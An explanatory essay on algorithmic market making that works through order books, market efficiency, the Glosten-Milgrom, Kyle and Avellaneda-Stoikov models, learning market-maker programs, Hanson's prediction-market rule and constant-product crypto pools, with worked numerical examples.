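# Algorithmic market making and how close traders of limited intelligence bring prices to efficiency

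## Efficient prices, efficient allocations and traders with limits

In algorithmic market making, a computer program offers to buy an asset at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher one, and it revises both prices as orders and news arrive. Economists call any trader who does this, human or machine, a market maker. Programs now post most of the quotes on the large electronic exchanges, and they work with only some of the relevant data, little time to compute, and often no model of the market they trade in.

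Economists have long asked how traders who each know very little can together produce sensible prices. Programs make the question easier to study because a researcher can state exactly what information a program receives and how it picks its quotes. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a sensible price. "Efficient" can mean that goods go to the people who value them most or that prices already reflect what there is to know about an asset, and a market can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

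### The order book

Most exchanges run a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can name prices at any moment and a trade takes place as soon as somebody accepts another trader's price. They usually do this with an order book, a running list of the offers that nobody has yet accepted. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use one. In Europe, trading on the book made up roughly 75 to 80 percent of share volume between 2022 and 2025, according to ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities regulator. Continuous trading's share fell somewhat over those years, partly because of end-of-day auctions that match many orders at once, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable*.

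An order states a direction (buy or sell), a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. If an order in the book meets that price, the exchange matches the two orders immediately, and traders call the incoming one a market order. Otherwise the new order waits in the book as a limit order until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. The bid is the highest price among waiting buy orders, the ask is the lowest price among waiting sell orders, and the spread is the gap between them. In an example from *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010), the bid for Microsoft shares is $24.062 and the ask is $24.069. A trader who bought 1,000 shares at the ask and immediately sold them at the bid would lose $7 to the spread.

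Gould and colleagues work through a small order book in which the bid starts at $1.50 and the ask at $1.53. Each row below starts from that same book. A lot is the smallest quantity the market trades.

| Arriving order | Bid afterwards | Ask afterwards | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 3 lots at up to $1.48 | $1.50 | $1.53 | $0.03 |
| Buy 3 lots at up to $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.53 | $0.02 |
| Buy 3 lots at up to $1.55 | $1.50 | $1.54 | $0.04 |
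| Sell 4 lots at $1.47 or more | $1.48 | $1.53 | $0.05 |
| Sell 4 lots at $1.50 or more | $1.49 | $1.50 | $0.01 |

The buyer at $1.48 joins the queue behind better bids and leaves the best bid and ask unchanged. The buyer at $1.51 raises the best bid and narrows the spread. The buyer at $1.55 takes every lot on offer at $1.53, so the ask moves up. The two sell orders are both for four lots and differ only in their limits. With a limit of $1.47, the seller gets $1.50 for two lots, $1.49 for the third and $1.48 for the fourth, because a trade always happens at the price of the order that was already waiting. With a limit of $1.50, the seller trades two lots, and the other two stay in the book as the new ask.

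When several orders wait at the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest one first, a rule that *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) calls price-time priority. If two programs post the same quote, the one whose order arrives a few microseconds sooner gets the trade.

Before order books became common, a few large dealers published the only available prices, and everyone else could only accept or refuse them. In an order book, anyone can post a quote. A market maker there is a trader who keeps both a buy order and a sell order open, hoping that both will fill and that the spread will cover the risks of holding the asset and of trading with people who know more about it.

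### Efficient allocations

Suppose a market has three buyers and three sellers, each able to trade one unit of a good. The good is worth 10, 8 and 5 to the buyers, and it costs the sellers 2, 4 and 7 to supply. A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines only how they split it. If the buyers at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers at 2 and 4, the total gain is 18 − 6 = 12. No other set of trades yields a larger gain, since the remaining buyer would pay at most 5 and the remaining seller needs at least 7.

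Any single price from 5 to 7 brings this about. At a price of 6, for instance, exactly two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell. Economists call a price that balances the two sides a competitive equilibrium. The total gains from trade are largest at such a price, a standard result set out in CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*.

Suppose that the traders meet in an unlucky order. The buyer at 10 deals with the seller at 4, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and the buyer at 5 with the seller at 2. Each trade leaves both parties better off, and nobody has made a mistake that he could notice. The gains are 6, 1 and 3, which add up to 10, less than before even though there were more trades. Allocative efficiency is the gain that traders actually realise as a share of the largest gain possible, here 10/12, or 83 percent. The total falls short by 2 because a seller with a cost of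 7 and a buyer with a value of 5 traded, and neither would trade at the equilibrium price.

A market can also lose gains when people fail to make profitable trades. If only the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 had traded, the gain would have been 8, or 67 percent of the maximum. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) distinguish this loss from the one that occurs when traders displace others who are better placed, and they regard displacement as more fundamental to the purpose of markets. They also point out that resale corrects displacement, since a buyer who values a unit at 5 would gladly sell it to someone who missed out and values it at 8. Resale is often impractical for services and perishable goods, but it is central to asset markets.

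Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, tested whether real people find the right trades when each of them knows only their own number. He gave each buyer a card with the most that buyer could pay and each seller a card with the least that seller could accept, and let them shout offers in periods of five to ten minutes. In his first test the cards implied an equilibrium price of $2.00, which no participant could have worked out. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth, and the typical distance of individual trades from $2.00 fell from 11.8 percent to 3.5 percent of that price. Smith reissued the same values and costs every period, which gave prices time to settle, but he conceded that conditions in real markets seldom stay so constant.

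### Efficient prices

Unlike the good in the example, a share pays the same dividends to whoever owns it, which makes it possible to ask whether its price is right. The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth given all its future payouts, and price discovery is the process by which trading moves the price towards that value. In a laboratory the experimenter knows the fundamental value because they set the payouts, but in a real market nobody knows it and researchers can only estimate it.

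A market is informationally efficient with respect to some body of information if prices already reflect it, so that trading on it earns no excess profit. Competition is supposed to bring this about. Traders with a signal that an asset will be worth more bid up its price until they can no longer profit from the signal. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama Efficient Markets and the Nobel Prize* attributes much of the dispute over efficient markets to readers who take "efficient" in its everyday sense.

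The standard classification comes from the Chicago economist Eugene Fama. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, sorted the tests by the information at issue:

- In the weak form, prices reflect everything in the record of past prices, so no rule for reading charts beats the market.
- In the semi-strong form, prices also reflect public information such as earnings announcements and stock splits.
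- In the strong form, prices reflect all information, including what only a few insiders know.

Suppose a company's shares trade at 100, and its directors learn that they have won a contract that raises the fundamental value to 120. Until they announce it, a price of 100 can be efficient in the semi-strong sense, failing only the strong form, even though it is 20 below the value. Informational efficiency is therefore different from closeness to fundamental value, and the two coincide only when the information in question is good enough to reveal the value.

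Fama also saw that the phrase "fully reflect" has no testable content by itself. To make it testable, one has to say what return investors should expect from an asset, given the information. Efficiency then means that the difference between the actual return and this expected return averages zero, whatever the information happens to be:

E[ r − E(r | Φ) | Φ ] = 0

Here r is the return over the next period and Φ is the information. E(r | Φ) has to come from a theory of how markets reward risk. Suppose a share costs 100 today and everyone expects it to be worth 110 in a year. If 10 percent is the proper reward for its risk, the price is exactly right. If 4 percent is proper, the price should be about 105.8, and the share is underpriced. A researcher who finds that such shares return 10 percent on average cannot tell from the data whether the market is inefficient or her idea of the proper reward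 is wrong. Similarly, as Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide Over Market Efficiency* explains, one needs a model to decide how far a price should have moved after a company beats its earnings target.

Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Two decades later, in the sequel *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) concluded that because of this problem, precise statements about how efficient a market is would probably remain impossible. This is a strong reason to take laboratory and simulated markets seriously even though they are artificial, because the right price in them is known.

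In the 1991 review, Fama reported that the predictable part of share returns is small over days, weeks and months, but as much as 40 percent of the variance over two to ten years. He discussed a simple model by the economists Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers that could explain this. In the model, the fundamental value stays constant while the price wanders away from it and drifts back very slowly. If one percent of the gap closes each day on average, the size of today's gap accounts for only half a percent of the variance in tomorrow's price change, which a trader would hardly notice. Over 250 trading days, it accounts for about 46 percent. Such a market passes almost any test of day-ahead predictability, yet its prices can be far from value for months. Fama cautioned that long swings in the return that investors reasonably require would produce the same pattern, so the joint-hypothesis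 problem remains at long horizons.

### Traders with limits

The textbook trader who makes markets efficient has all the relevant information and draws every correct conclusion from it. The economist Herbert Simon thought this was unrealistic for anyone. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), a draft for the RAND Corporation, proposed a model of choice for organisms with limited computational ability. The article published in 1955 is the usual starting point for what economists now call bounded rationality, meaning decision making limited by the information, time and computation available.

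In the article Simon described someone selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. She cannot compare all the offers she will get, so she sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. He made a similar point with chess. Sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but by looking only for clearly winning positions he cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. How well such rules of thumb work depends a good deal on the setting.

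A trading program faces the same kind of limits. Its data are incomplete, since it may receive prices and orders but not the reasons behind them. Its computation is finite, so it can examine only some of the patterns in those data and some of the possible quotes. It must also act quickly, because an exchange that fills the earliest order first puts slower programs at a disadvantage. Simon likewise noted that an organism's top speed restricts the choices open to it. The program's limits also conflict, because more data take longer to process and the price may move in the meantime.

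According to an old argument, traders' limits don't matter in the long run, because traders who decide badly lose money to those who decide well and eventually leave. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) examines this argument with an evolutionary model in which each type of trading behaviour grows or shrinks according to how well it performs. The paper proves that when the types complement one another and their costs differ only moderately, the market settles into a stable mixture in which boundedly rational traders survive. In theory, then, competition need not always eliminate them, but it remains open which real markets meet the model's conditions.

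If traders will always have limits, perfect efficiency is a poor standard for judging them, and it is a poor standard anyway because nobody would pay to gather information that prices already revealed for free. Fama preferred a weaker standard, under which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it costs more than it earns. Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, would judge a market by whether it looks efficient to a participant with a given amount of computing power. On his account, a price series may seem random to a simple program but contain a pattern that a stronger one can use.

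Better trading algorithms can make prices more useful to some observers and less useful to others. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, simulated a market of neural-network traders and measured how much seeing the price helped outside observers forecast dividends. As stronger networks spread among the traders, this benefit rose by 12.4 percent for an observer with little computing capacity and fell by 6.8 percent for an observer with a lot. Prices reflected more analysis of public records and less private news.

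To judge how close market-making algorithms and the limited traders around them bring prices and allocations to efficiency, we have to specify the relevant information, the time horizon and an achievable benchmark for comparison.

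## How a market maker sets prices when others know more

A market maker offers to trade with anyone, so it will sometimes trade with people who know more. Informed traders buy when its ask is too low and sell when its bid is too high, and economists call the resulting loss adverse selection. The market maker can recover this loss only from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early description of the business, in which a dealer survives only if gains from noise traders exceed losses to informed ones. A wider spread helps with both, but rival dealers limit how wide it can get. Two models from 1985 give the resulting prices, and researchers still judge trading algorithms against them.

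### Quotes that break even

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a market where traders arrive one at a time. Each sees a bid and an ask and can buy one unit, sell one unit or leave. The market maker has no costs and is indifferent to risk, and competition pushes the expected profit on every trade to zero.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and everyone will learn which later. Twenty percent of traders already know. The other 80 percent are noise traders, who are equally likely to buy or sell whatever the quotes are.

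Let the ask be A. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the next trader is informed and the value is 100, so the market maker sells for A something worth 100. With probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the next trader is a noise trader who buys. This purchase gives no clue to the value, so on average the market maker gains A − 50. The two balance when

0.1 × (100 − A) = 0.4 × (A − 50)

which gives A = 60. The market maker loses 40 on one arrival in ten and gains 10 on four arrivals in ten. The same reasoning for the other side gives a bid of 40. The spread is therefore 20, although it costs the market maker nothing to trade. At an ask of 61 a rival could quote 60.50, take all the buyers and still make money, while at 59 the market maker would lose on average.

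One can also derive the ask of 60 from what a purchase reveals about the value. If the value is 100, 60 percent of arriving traders buy: all of the informed traders and half of the rest. If the value is 0, only 40 percent buy. Since the two values were equally likely beforehand, a purchase raises the probability of 100 to 0.6 and the expected value to 60. The ask therefore equals the market maker's estimate of the value after a purchase, so the market maker never regrets the sale. Economists call this break-even price the competitive quote, or the Glosten-Milgrom price.

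Suppose the first trader buys. The odds that the value is 100 rise from even to 1.5 to 1, because a purchase is 1.5 times as likely when the value is high. A second purchase would raise them to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69.2 percent, so the new ask is 69.2. A sale would bring the odds back to even, so the new bid is 50.

### How trading carries the price to the value

Every purchase multiplies the odds by 1.5 and every sale divides them by 1.5, so only the excess of purchases over sales matters. An excess of three puts the expected value at 77, an excess of five at 88 and an excess of twelve at 99.2. If the asset is worth 100, each trade is a purchase with probability 0.6 and a sale with probability 0.4. The excess grows by 0.2 per trade on average, so it takes an average of 60 trades to reach twelve.

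The price can move far from the true value. When the value is 100, there is a 30 percent chance that sales will at some point outnumber purchases by three, and the price will then have fallen to 23. Even so, the price is efficient in the semi-strong sense at every step. After a first purchase at 60, the next trade is a purchase at 69.2 with probability 0.52 or a sale at 50 with probability 0.48. The expected price of the next trade is therefore still 60, so a trader who knows only the public record cannot expect to profit from it.

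The share of informed traders determines the spread and how quickly the market maker learns the value. The table applies the same calculation to other shares. Its last two columns show how many more purchases than sales must occur before the probability of the high value exceeds 99 percent, and how many trades this takes on average when the value is high.

| Informed share | First bid | First ask | Excess purchases needed | Average number of trades |
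|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 52.5 | 46 | 920 |
| 10% | 45 | 55 | 23 | 230 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 | 12 | 60 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 5 | 10 |

Doubling the informed share from 10 to 20 percent doubles the spread and cuts the number of trades needed for the price to approach the true value to about a quarter. Glosten and Milgrom derive this pattern for small informed shares. A narrow spread is therefore poor evidence that a price is accurate. When 5 percent of traders are informed, the bid and ask are only 5 apart while the price is 50 from the true value, and the price stays far off for hundreds of trades.

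The noise traders in this example pay any price, but if they have limits, buying can stop altogether. Glosten and Milgrom consider a stock worth 1 or 11 and noise traders who differ in how much they want it, none of whom will pay more than twice its expected value. Suppose 30 percent of traders are informed and the market maker puts the chance of the high value at 30 percent, making the expected value 4. Raising the ask then drives away noise traders faster than it cuts the losses to informed ones, so no ask below 11 breaks even and buying stops. With no purchases to learn from, the market maker can't fix this, and buying doesn't resume until the information gets out some other way.

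This also reduces the gains from trade, because some noise traders who value the stock more than the market maker does can't buy it. The loss comes partly from requiring the market maker to break even on every trade. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone could be better off if a market maker with some monopoly power took losses on some trades and recouped them on others. They add that some exchanges limit their market makers' spreads.

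### How an informed trader hides in the crowd

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, informed traders trade one unit at a time without considering the next trade. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) studies an insider who chooses how much to trade, knowing that a large order will move the price.

The asset's value v follows a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σv. The insider knows v and submits an order for x shares. Noise traders submit a random total of u shares, with mean zero and standard deviation σu. Market makers see only the sum x + u, and competition forces them to set the price at the value they expect given that sum. Kyle shows that the price then responds to orders in a straight line:

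p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The number λ (lambda) is the price impact, or how far one extra share moves the price. Its size follows from two steps:

- The insider expects to earn (v − p₀ − λx) on each of x shares. Buying more raises the price of every share, so the profit is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), where the insider's own order has closed half of the gap between the price and the value.
- Market makers know that the insider behaves this way. Their best estimate of how much a share of order flow says about the value is λ = βσv²/(β²σv² + σu²), where β = 1/(2λ) is the insider's trading intensity.

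Solving the two together gives β = σu/σv and

λ = σv/(2σu)

Orders move the price more when the insider's information is likely to be more valuable, and less when there is more noise trading to conceal the insider's order. Suppose the asset's value has a standard deviation (σv) of 10 and noise orders have a standard deviation (σu) of 1,000 shares. The impact is then 0.005 per share, so a net order of 1,000 shares moves the price by 5. If the price starts at 100 and the value is 110, the insider buys 1,000 shares, the price rises to 105 on average, and the insider expects to make 5,000.

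On average, half of the insider's information ends up in the price, measured by variance. Trading therefore reduces the typical error in the price only from 10 to 7.1.

The insider's profit comes from the noise traders. When they are net buyers, they push the price up although the value has not changed, and so they overpay. Their average loss is λσu² = ½σvσu, or 5,000 in the example. This equals the insider's average profit, so the market makers keep none of it. In return, noise traders get to trade immediately. Their losses make private information worth having, and an insider who spent 4,000 to learn the value would still gain 1,000 on average.

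In Kyle's model, doubling the amount of noise trading leaves the price as informative as before. An order of a given size moves the price half as much, and the insider trades twice as much and earns twice as much. Kyle points out that this result depends on the insider being risk-neutral.

Kyle then extends the model to continuous trading over a day. The insider now spreads orders out, because a large early trade would move the price against later ones. Information enters the price at a constant rate, and by the close the price equals the asset's value. The insider makes twice as much as in the single round, again at the noise traders' expense.

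### Quotes that manage a stockpile

The market makers in both models can hold or owe any amount of the asset at no cost. Real firms can lose a lot if the price moves while they hold a large position. *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) derives the quotes for a small market maker who dislikes that risk.

Their solution has two steps. First the program computes a reservation price, which is what one more unit is worth to a trader who already holds a certain amount:

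r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the mid-price, halfway between the market's best bid and best ask. The inventory q is the number of units held, and it is negative when the market maker has sold more than it owned. Risk aversion is γ (gamma), σ² is the variance of the mid-price per unit of time, and T − t is the time left until trading ends. Next, the program places its bid and ask at equal distances around r, with a total spread of

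γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

The first term compensates the market maker for the risk of holding inventory. In the second, k measures how quickly the rate of orders falls as a quote moves away from the mid-price. When k is large, customers are sensitive to price, so the spread has to be narrow.

Avellaneda and Stoikov ran their simulations with a mid-price of s = 100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and one unit of time. A market maker with nothing in stock quotes 99.15 and 100.85 at the start. With two units in stock, the reservation price falls to 99.20 and the quotes to 98.35 and 100.05. The ask is then 0.05 above the mid-price and the bid 1.65 below it, so in the model the next order is eleven times as likely to reduce the stock as to add to it.

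Over 1,000 simulated sessions, the strategy earned 65.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. A program that used the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price earned 68.4, with a standard deviation of 12.7. The adjustment reduced average profit by about 5 percent and the standard deviation by about half. When Avellaneda and Stoikov raised γ to 1, the strategy limited risk so strongly that it earned only 31.4, compared with 44.0 for the centred quotes.

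This model describes how to run a market-making business. It leaves out price discovery, because the mid-price moves independently of orders and an incoming order carries no information about value. But the formula does show that quotes can move without any change in value when the market maker has bought too much.

Glosten and Milgrom found a way to tell apart the causes of a spread. If the spread only covers costs, prices bounce between bid and ask, so a fall tends to follow a rise. If it only covers adverse selection, each trade permanently changes the market maker's estimate of the asset's value, and successive price changes are uncorrelated. The strength of the bounce therefore helps indicate how much of the spread comes from informed trading, although one also needs to know how much public news arrived between trades.

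### What the market maker has to know

The formulas are simple because the market maker in each model starts out with a great deal of knowledge:

- In Glosten and Milgrom's model, it knows which values are possible and how likely each one is. It also knows the probability that the next trader is informed, and how noise traders respond to prices.
- Kyle's market makers know the spread of possible values, the typical size of noise orders, and that there is exactly one insider, who trades optimally.
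- Avellaneda and Stoikov's market maker knows how volatile the price is and how the flow of orders falls off with distance. It takes the mid-price as correct.

Few trading firms would know all of these numbers. Yang (2025), in *Discussion on “Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets”*, remarks that assuming everybody knows the market environment seems too demanding. *A Limit Order Market with Uncertain Informed Trading Participation* (2026) stresses that participants are unsure whether informed traders are even present, let alone how actively they trade.

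The informed share is probably the most important of these unknowns. In *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026), the part of the spread that covers adverse selection is proportional to it. In the example with values of 0 and 100, the first spread is 100 times the share, so it is proportional too. Suppose the true share is 20 percent but the market maker believes it is 10 percent, and so quotes 45 and 55. It loses an average of 9 per arriving trader to the informed and earns only 4 from the rest, a net loss of 5. It also adjusts its prices too slowly, needing 115 trades instead of 60 to become nearly sure of a high value.

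Now suppose the market maker believes that the share of informed traders is 40 percent. It quotes 30 and 70, and any better-informed rival takes its customers. If it has no rival, it becomes nearly certain of the asset's value after only 30 trades on average, but there is a 9 percent chance that at some point it will price an asset worth 100 at less than 1. With the correct share, that chance is below 1 percent.

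### A program that estimates the value

*A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model* (Das, 2005) describes a program that computes Glosten and Milgrom's quotes in a more complicated market than theirs. The simulated stock's value changes once in a thousand periods on average, by an amount with a standard deviation of 50 cents. Informed traders observe this value with a typical error of 5 cents.

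The program keeps a probability for every possible value, cent by cent. To find the bid, it starts at its current estimate of the value and tries lower and lower prices until it finds the one closest to the expected value if a trader sells at that price. It finds the ask in the same way, going up. After each order, it raises the probabilities of the values that make the order more likely and lowers the others. A period without any order suggests that the value lies between the bid and the ask.

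Just after the value changes, the program's old quotes are wrong, or "stale", and informed traders profit from them. Fast firms race one another to trade against such quotes. The program responds by making its spread much wider, then narrows it as orders come in. With half of the traders informed, the spread was back to normal within about thirty trades, whether the typical change was 50 cents or a dollar.

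In a market where 70 percent of traders were informed, the program's break-even quotes had an average spread of 0.35 cents and lost 0.06 cents per period, so they were very close to the competitive quote. Lowering the bid and raising the ask by one cent each increased the average spread to 2.28 cents and turned the loss into a profit of 1.17 cents. But with no limit on its inventory, the program held or owed nearly 1,400 shares on average. Das then lowered both quotes by a tenth of a cent for each share the program held and raised them by the same amount for each share it owed. The average position fell to about ten shares, profit fell to 0.76 cents, and the standard deviation of profit fell from 9.4 cents to 0.07 cents.

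These are good results, but Das helped the program by giving it the share of informed traders, the typical size of a change in value and, most importantly, an alert whenever the value changed, though not the size or direction of the change. Without the alert, the program had to infer changes in value from the orders, and it started its estimation afresh whenever purchases exceeded sales by five over the last ten periods, or the reverse. Its profit of 0.77 cents per period became a loss of 0.66 cents. The average error in its estimate of the value grew from 0.75 to 4.56 cents, and the spread nearly doubled.

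Das took the experiment as a sign that market makers can detect such changes by themselves, and he regarded this crude rule as a first attempt. His results also show that limited knowledge hurt the program most when it couldn't tell that its old beliefs were out of date. Otherwise, it could easily work out the value from orders.

### Programs that start with less

Das's program contains a model of the market, but other programs don't. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) studies two or more market makers who compete without knowing how likely each value is. One trader, who knows the value and has to trade, buys if it is above the midpoint of the best quotes and sells if it is below. In equilibrium, the market makers earn nothing on average from either buying or selling. For instance, if every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, they bid 25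 and ask 75. For many common distributions, the spread is proportional to the standard deviation of the value, so a wide spread in a volatile market does not prove collusion.

Onger and Foscari also prove that programs using a certain family of learning methods approach the zero-profit quotes, on average over time, as the smallest allowed price step shrinks. These methods guarantee that, in the long run, a program could not have done better by always replacing a particular quote with another. The proof requires an extra condition on how the values are distributed, and it does not cover other learning methods. Some of the most common of these, such as the trial-and-error method called Q-learning, can settle on spreads above the competitive level.

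### When more informed traders help

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, competition holds the market maker's profit at zero whatever the share of informed traders. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) examined a market where market makers can earn a profit and the price comes from their own order book. Four kinds of program posted quotes in the book, and each learned from repeated play how to increase its wealth without building up a large position. Two received a rough estimate of the asset's value. Simulated customers sent orders in bursts, and a set share of them were informed. The informed customers bought more eagerly the further the price was below the asset's value and sold more eagerly the further it was above.

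Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin report each program's average final wealth over 400 test sessions. Added up over the four programs, the results are:

| Informed share | Calm market | Volatile market |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.8 |

Their explanation is that informed traders take a market maker's money but also pull the price back towards the value. When there are few of them, the price can drift away for a long time and then turn suddenly. In one session with an informed share of 1 percent, the asset was overpriced for almost half the time, until the price dropped back and left the programs holding the wrong inventory. With an informed share of 95 percent, the price stayed within one or two ticks of the value (a tick is the smallest price step), inventories stayed small and wealth grew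 steadily.

The gain did not come from wider spreads. The width of the programs' spreads was almost unrelated to the informed share, whereas the two are tightly linked in Glosten and Milgrom's model. The programs did learn to manage inventory much as Avellaneda and Stoikov recommend, offering the asset closer to the mid-price and in larger amounts when they held too much of it.

An earlier study by Barucci and colleagues (2025) found that more informed traders make a market maker worse off. In that model the reference price comes from outside, so informed traders cause losses without improving it. The two studies therefore disagree about whether informed orders move the price that the market maker relies on. Informed orders do move that price in a real order book, which favours the newer study. Glosten and Milgrom had noted that extra informed trading widens the spread at first but can narrow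 it later, because prices reflect the private information sooner.

Still, there is little evidence of a steady benefit. Most of the improvement comes between 1 and 10 percent, and in the volatile market the totals are erratic, falling from 11.5 at a share of 95 percent to 2.7 at 99 percent, then rising to 12.8 at 100 percent. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin ran further experiments in which the informed share and the volatility changed along the way, and in nearly all of them the programs did worst with no informed traders at all. This suggests that the poor results at low shares came mainly from a price that nobody was correcting, rather than from the few informed traders.

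## Market makers that follow a fixed formula

Das's program estimated a stock's value from the orders it received. An automated market maker instead computes its price by a fixed formula from what traders have bought and sold so far. It receives no news, no estimate of the value and no information about who is trading, so its price can become accurate only if traders correct it, and they will do so only if they gain by it.

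### Paying traders to correct the price

A prediction market sells shares that pay 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so the price of a share can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. Often too few people want to bet on a question at the same moment, and the order book stands almost empty. In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a program that would trade with anyone at any time. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, sets out his formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule:

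C(q) = b · ln( exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

Here qᵢ is the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold, n is the number of possible outcomes and b is a constant that the operator chooses. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of the next sliver of a share is the slope of this function:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / ( exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

The prices of all outcomes always add up to 1. Suppose there are two outcomes, b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so each price is 0.50. The table shows what happens as traders buy more shares in the first outcome.

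| Shares bought | Total paid | Price afterwards | Operator's loss if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.1 | 0.62 | 21.9 |
| 100 | 62.0 | 0.73 | 38.0 |
| 200 | 143.4 | 0.88 | 56.6 |
| 400 | 332.5 | 0.98 | 67.5 |
| 800 | 730.7 | 0.9997 | 69.3 |

The loss levels off at b · ln 2, or 69.3. With n outcomes that start at equal prices, the loss cannot exceed b · ln n, however much people trade.

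The operator spends this money to get accurate prices. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains that a trader who moves the price of an outcome from p to p′ gains b · ln(p′/p) if that outcome happens. Suppose a trader believes the true probability is 0.7. She expects to gain 6.9 if she buys until the price is 0.62, 8.2 if she continues to 0.70, and only 5.4 if she continues to 0.80. She therefore does best by moving the price to the probability she believes is true. The next trader has the same incentive, starting from her price.

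The formula contains no model of the market, but choosing b amounts to guessing how much information an order carries. If b is 2.47 and people trade one share at a time, Hanson's rule moves its price exactly as the market maker did in the earlier Glosten-Milgrom example with 20 percent informed traders. For a share that pays 100, the first buyer in that example paid the break-even price of 60, but under Hanson's rule she would pay 55, an average of the prices along the way from 50 to 60. Traders therefore get a better price than break-even on every trade, which is how the subsidy reaches them.

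The operator has to fix b without knowing how many people will trade. If the trader who believes the probability is 0.7 has only 20 dollars, she can bring the price to 0.70 for 10.2 dollars when b is 20, but when b is 100 her money runs out once the price reaches 0.59. A large b lets people trade large amounts at a steady price, but the price stays near its arbitrary starting point if there are few traders or they have little money. With a small b, each trader can move the price a lot, even one who is wrong.

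No formula removes this trade-off. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) shows that among market makers with the same worst-case loss, none can offer steadier prices than another at every price level. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) proposes letting a program adjust the setting as trading proceeds, which would restore some of the learning that the fixed formula leaves out. Operators still use Hanson's rule. Gensyn's *delphi lmsr technical report* (2025) describes Delphi, a blockchain market that uses the rule and in which outside investors fund the bounded loss in return for trading fees.

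### Pools that hold two assets

Crypto exchanges adapted the idea. On a decentralised exchange, which runs as a program on a blockchain, investors deposit two assets in a pool and anyone can swap one for the other. In 2025, trading volume on the ten largest decentralised exchanges was about a fifth of that on the ten largest centralised ones, according to *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026). Most decentralised exchanges use such pools.

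The best-known formula keeps the product of a pool's two holdings constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 coins and 200,000 dollars. The product is 20 million, and the price of a coin is the ratio of the holdings, 2,000 dollars. If the price on other exchanges rises to 2,200 dollars, the pool's price stays at 2,000 dollars until someone trades with it.

An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences between markets, now buys coins from the pool until its price is 2,200 too, which leaves the pool with 95.35 coins and 209,762 dollars. He has paid 9,762 dollars for 4.65 coins, or about 2,098 each, and sells them elsewhere for 10,238. Ignoring fees, he gains 476 dollars, and the investors in the pool have 476 dollars less than if they had kept their original coins and cash.

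Suppose the outside price then falls back to 2,000. An arbitrageur buys 4.65 coins elsewhere for 9,307 dollars and sells them to the pool for 9,762, earning another 454. The pool again holds 100 coins and 200,000 dollars. The investors have lost nothing compared with simply holding the assets, which is why people in the industry use the term "impermanent loss".

Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues argue in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) that this is the wrong comparison. Their benchmark is a portfolio that always holds as many coins as the pool but trades them at the outside price. In the example, it sells 4.65 coins at 2,200 dollars and buys them back at 2,000, for a profit of 931 dollars. The pool makes the same trades at worse prices and earns nothing from them. They call this shortfall of 931 dollars loss-versus-rebalancing, and it equals the total profit from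 the two arbitrages.

To calculate the loss, let V be the value of the pool, half of which is always in coins, and let the outside price change by a small fraction r.

- The constant-product formula changes the number of coins by a fraction r/2, so the arbitrageur trades coins worth r/2 × V/2 = rV/4.
- He trades at an average price halfway between the old and the new one, so he gains half of r on each dollar, or r²V/8 in total.

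Over many small price changes, the loss per unit of time is σ²/8 of the pool's value, where σ is the volatility of the price. For a coin whose price typically moves by 5 percent a day, this is 0.03 percent a day, or about 11 percent a year. A pool that charges a fee of 0.3 percent needs other customers to trade about a tenth of its value every day to make up for this loss.

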